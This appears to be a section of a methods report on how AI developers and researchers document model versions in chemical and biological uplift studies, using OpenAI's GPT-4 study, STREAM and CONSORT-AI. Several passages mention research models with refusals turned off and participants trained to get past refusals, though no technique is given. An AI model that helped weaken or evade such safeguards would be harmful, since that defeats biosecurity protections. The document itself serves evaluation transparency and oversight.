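*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for AI developers. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in model reports, also called system cards. To earn partial credit on the version criterion, a developer must say whether any version it tested was identical to the deployed one, and which versions had all the deployment safeguards. If no tested version was identical, full credit also requires an estimate of how the tested versions' capabilities differ from the deployed model's, though a short description in words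 is enough.

Two neighboring criteria cover most of the other parts of a model version. One covers the active safeguards, any attempts to bypass them, and how much refusals affected the results. The other covers prompts and tools and, for full credit, settings such as temperature and compute limits. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the version criterion with a fictional model and give each tested copy its own label and a timestamp accurate to the second.

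The accuracy of an estimated difference in capability depends on the test used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example involving two OpenAI models, o1 and o3. Both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio later used a harder format, in which models had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that used the easier format to compare a checkpoint with its final model could miss a difference of that size and call the checkpoint representative.

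McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for benchmarks and warn that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. For those studies, they provisionally advise stating which models "the treatment group" could use, whether safeguards were on, and what tools were available. This wording refers to a single treatment group, but OpenAI's GPT-4 study had two. A report on that study could follow the advice by listing both model versions without explaining who used which.

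The principles by Kelly and colleagues are for randomized trials of AI, but none of their 33 guidelines is devoted to the model version. The closest are guideline 19, on naming the AI tool, population and comparison condition in the title, and guideline 29, on checking whether results are sensitive to changes in the AI system during the study. The main text recommends pinning model versions and notes that studies often don't report them. But the closest thing to an instruction to report the version is in an appendix, which lists it among the details to disclose at the lowest of four levels of transparency. The lack of a dedicated guideline is surprising, because Kelly and colleagues criticize earlier standards for assuming that a treatment stays the same, and list an unreported version, temperature or system prompt as a threat to transparency.

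Guideline 4 partly fills the gap by telling researchers to share a completed checklist from CONSORT-AI or its counterpart for trial protocols. CONSORT is the main standard for reporting randomized trials in medicine. Its AI extension, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, builds on the 25-item version from 2010, which the 30-item *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced. By Kelly and colleagues' count, the extension adds 14 items, on subjects including algorithm versions and policies on updates.

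| Standard | Written for | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, criterion 3(i) | Chemical and biological benchmarks | "Does the report specify the exact model version(s) tested?" |
| STREAM, advice on uplift studies | Chemical and biological uplift studies | State "which AI models the treatment group was given access to" |
| Kelly and colleagues, disclosure level | Randomized trials of AI | Report "AI model, version, parameters, and prompt protocol" |
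| CONSORT 2025, item 1b | All randomized trials | "Structured summary of the trial design, methods, results, and conclusions" |
| CONSORT-AI | Medical trials of AI | Adds items on algorithm versions and updates |

Neither STREAM nor Kelly and colleagues' guidelines require researchers to state which model version each participant group used. One extra item would cover this, such as "State which model version each group used in each arm, and any change during the study."

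The model version can also go in CONSORT's diagram of how participants move through a trial. CONSORT 2025 concentrates on trials with two groups, but the diagram is easy to extend to four. If each treatment box named its model version, a reader of the GPT-4 study would immediately see that the experts and students in the treatment groups had different versions.

### Legal duties

Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models. They also cite the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, among the government documents that discuss uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues call tests for dangerous capabilities a key component of the Code. But a month after its publication, they wrote that there was still no widely used standard for documenting those tests, so the Code had apparently not settled how much detail developers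 should give about the version they tested.

Paskov and colleagues write that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), lists publishing safety frameworks and reporting safety incidents among the duties under both laws. Neither account mentions a duty to name the model version used in a human trial, or the version each group used. Until a regulator requires this, researchers should do it voluntarily as good practice.

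### Audits of compliance

Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests in these reports, two analysts graded every criterion independently. All three authors then settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to respond.

At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison at least partly, but the reports met far fewer for individual tests. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. None of the reports fully described the prompts, tools, settings and other methods the developer used to draw out the model's abilities. Readers therefore lacked some information about the model version in the broad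 sense, even where a report named the model precisely.

These reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, which suggests that other reports from the period were worse. The audit excluded uplift studies, so it provides no evidence about how well developers report versions in human trials.

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked published trials of medical AI against the reporting guideline CONSORT-AI. Anyone auditing uplift studies in the same way would first have to decide which details of the model version every study should report.

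### A version record

A simple record has one row for each group in each arm, so a study of experts and non-experts with and without a model has at least four rows. Researchers can fill in most of the record from the message logs described earlier.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Exact identifier | The dated snapshot or the developer's internal label, not just the product name |
| Stage of release | Pre-release checkpoint, research version or deployed version |
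| Safeguards | Whether refusal training and each filter were on, off or loosened |
| System prompt | The full text, or a summary and the reason for withholding the rest |
| Tools | Every tool available, including those nobody used |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits |
| Access dates | The group's first and last sessions |
| Changes during the study | What changed, when, and how many sessions came afterward |
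| Refusal rate | The number of refusals, the total they come from, and how the researchers counted |
| Known differences from the deployed version | Differences in training, safeguards, tools and measured ability |

An empty cell is ambiguous, so researchers should write "none", "unknown" or "withheld". If they write "none" under changes, they should also explain how they looked for them. If some participants in a group used a second version, they need their own row. Researchers should report the number of participants in each row and whether they chose the version themselves.

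Control arms need rows too, although most fields will not apply. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines increasingly include AI, so the row should give the dates, the search engines allowed, and whether their AI features were off.

McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the model report itself. The same rule makes sense for the version record, because readers might otherwise have to combine a system card, a blog post and a technical appendix to find out whether two groups used the same model.

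### The record for the GPT-4 study

The next two tables fill in the record for OpenAI's GPT-4 study. "Not stated" means the information is not in the text of OpenAI's write-up, though it may be in the data files OpenAI also released.

| Group and arm | Exact identifier | Stage of release | Safeguards | System prompt | Tools | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, internet only | No model | – | – | – | Internet, with generative AI banned | – |
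| Experts, internet and GPT-4 | Not stated | Research version | Answered risky questions directly; filters not stated | Not stated | None in the model | Not stated |
| Students, internet only | No model | – | – | – | Internet, with generative AI banned | – |
| Students, internet and GPT-4 | Equivalent to gpt-4-0613 | Deployed version | Standard refusals; filters not stated | Not stated | None in the model | Not stated |

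| Group and arm | Access dates | Changes during the study | Refusals and errors | Known differences from the deployed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, internet only | Not stated | Not stated | – | – |
| Experts, internet and GPT-4 | Not stated | Not stated | 3 conversations (about 1%) by text search; 17 responses by classifier | Did not refuse by design; longer lists; more statistics and web addresses; no tools |
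| Students, internet only | Not stated | Not stated | – | – |
| Students, internet and GPT-4 | Not stated | Not stated | 30 conversations (about 10%) by text search; 28 responses by classifier | No tools |

OpenAI reported the most important fact, that the two treatment arms used different versions. It also published refusal counts for each group, which few developers do. Its write-up would probably satisfy STREAM's version criterion, because one of the versions matched a public snapshot and OpenAI explained how the other differed. The study still has a version confound. STREAM measures how well developers report their tests, so a badly designed comparison can get a full score.

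The missing entries would help readers interpret the results. If the students' model had safety instructions in its system prompt and the experts' model did not, some of the difference in refusals came from the prompt rather than training. Without access dates, readers cannot check whether experts and students took part in the same weeks and used the same search engines. OpenAI served both versions through a secure endpoint that was open only during the experiment, so an unnoticed public update probably did not affect them, but OpenAI does not say that the versions stayed fixed.

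Refusal counts should also come with a note on any training participants had in getting past refusals. OpenAI's session on language models introduced participants to common ways of doing this. These students may have met fewer refusals than ordinary customers would, because they knew how to avoid them, or more, because they kept trying. Their refusal rate is therefore not a good estimate of the public's.

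OpenAI could have filled most of these gaps with one line each. Publishing the session dates or the temperature setting seems very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

### How to word the results

OpenAI's write-up presents the uplift figures in both a poor and a good way. The overview gives 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students in the same sentence and says only that the treatment groups had GPT-4. The write-up doesn't mention the research version until it explains the study's design, so someone who quoted only the overview would present the two figures as results for one model.

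The section on completeness is better because it attributes the 0.41-point uplift to students with GPT-4 and the 0.82-point uplift to experts with "research-only GPT-4". Anyone who quotes that sentence will also report the version difference. It would have been clearer to write that the students had "standard GPT-4", since "GPT-4" alone could refer to either version.

When groups used different model versions, the version should appear beside every uplift estimate, including in column headings and chart legends. If everyone in the treatment arms used the same version, naming it once in the abstract and once in the methods is enough.

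Kelly and colleagues offer a template for claims that makes the model version easier to report. It has slots for the population and task, the AI access condition, the effect and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison condition and the study period, followed by a statement of how far the finding generalizes. The model version belongs in the slot for the access condition. If experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, a claim that experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did does not fit the template, because that slot would need two versions. Kelly and colleagues say that a claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes further than the evidence.

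Here is an invented sentence of the kind that a news report or literature review might contain:

"GPT-4 helped experts three and a half times as much as students (0.88 points compared with 0.25), which suggests that people need expertise to benefit from AI."

The arithmetic is right, but the sentence uses one name for two versions, credits the whole difference to expertise and ignores chance. A correct account is longer:

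Experts with a research version of GPT-4 that rarely refused scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale than experts with only the internet. Students with the standard version, which refused more often, scored 0.25 points higher than students with only the internet. Neither uplift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Because the groups used different versions, the study cannot show which group gains more from the same model.

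An abstract may not have room for every detail about the model versions, but it can include one sentence: "Experts used a research version that did not refuse and students used the standard version, so their uplifts are not directly comparable." Leaving this for the limitations section is risky because many readers never reach it.

A paper that reports an average across both treatment arms should also report the share of participants on each version. If the study tested the model only with its safeguards on, the paper should replace "the model provided no significant uplift" with "the model provided no significant uplift with its safeguards on".

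### What researchers can justifiably withhold

Some details of these studies are dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues do not expect developers to release information that could create meaningful national security risks, such as instructions for critical steps of an attack or methods for undermining safeguards. OpenAI withheld its task list and grading rubric for the same reason. A system prompt or participants' messages could also show readers how to get harmful answers.

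Commercial reasons for withholding details can also be legitimate. The identifier of an unreleased model may reveal a company's release plans, and a full account of how a checkpoint differs from the final model may reveal training methods. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out details of how they drew out a model's abilities because those details have commercial value. But some commercial reasons expire, and a company can usually publish a withheld identifier once the product is on sale.

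Security and commercial concerns cannot justify hiding the fact that two groups used different versions, because that fact reveals no dangerous knowledge or trade secrets. OpenAI disclosed such a difference in 2024, along with the refusal counts. A developer that wants to protect a model's name can call the versions A and B. Readers would then know which comparisons to distrust. They still could not link the results to a product, which is also the problem with RAND's unnamed models.

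### Disclosure to auditors and governments

A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that researchers with sensitive results consult advisory boards of scientific and subject experts, which might include national security advisers for a study of bioterrorism. A board could give an independent opinion on which details are too dangerous to publish, so that the developer would not decide alone. Interviewees saw documentation as a matter of how much detail to give each audience, not as a choice between openness and secrecy.

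The version record could be divided among three audiences like this:

| Detail | Public report | Independent auditor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether groups used different versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identifier | Neutral label until release, then the exact one | Exact | Exact |
| Safeguards | On, off or loosened | Which filters, with what settings | Also how participants got past them |
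| System prompt | Summary | Full text | Full text |
| Refusals | Rate for each group | Rate for each group and task | Also the transcripts |
| Difference from the deployed version | Likely direction and rough size | Test results | Test results, including on dangerous tasks |

Under STREAM, a developer can keep sensitive details of such a record private without losing credit if it confirms in the model report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about it. Reed and colleagues applied the same rule in their audit.

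The statement has to be specific to be useful. If an auditor writes only that it "reviewed the evaluation", readers cannot tell whether it looked at model versions. A better statement would be: "We examined the server logs for every treatment session. All experts used version A and all students used version B. Neither version changed during the study, and both had the same system prompt."

To show why a developer's own assurance may not be enough, McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are a good reason to want confirmation from someone who does not profit from the result, though they are not evidence that any AI developer has misreported an uplift study. Honest mistakes are also likely when several teams prepare a model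 report under time pressure, and an auditor could catch those too.

An auditor's statement has limits, because the auditor usually sees only what the developer provides and may depend on the developer for future work. Even with the statement, outside researchers cannot repeat a study if they don't know which version it used. Kelly and colleagues argue that the strength of a causal claim should depend on how far others can verify it. If a trial keeps the version secret but includes a detailed auditor's statement, it could reasonably inform decisions about that developer's own model, but it would be a weak basis for general claims about how experts and novices benefit from AI.

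Outside researchers should settle these questions before the study begins. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that contracts can guarantee the right to publish, though Paskov and colleagues caution that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power. A university team that needs a developer's permission to use a research version has little, but it can still ask for written agreement on which fields of the version record it may publish, and when. Under Kelly and colleagues' guideline 23, the team should also disclose any free model access as support from the company under evaluation.

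If the developer will not let researchers reveal that the groups used different versions, the researchers should leave the comparison between the groups out of the paper. They can still publish each group's uplift separately, provided they accurately describe the safeguards of the version that group used.
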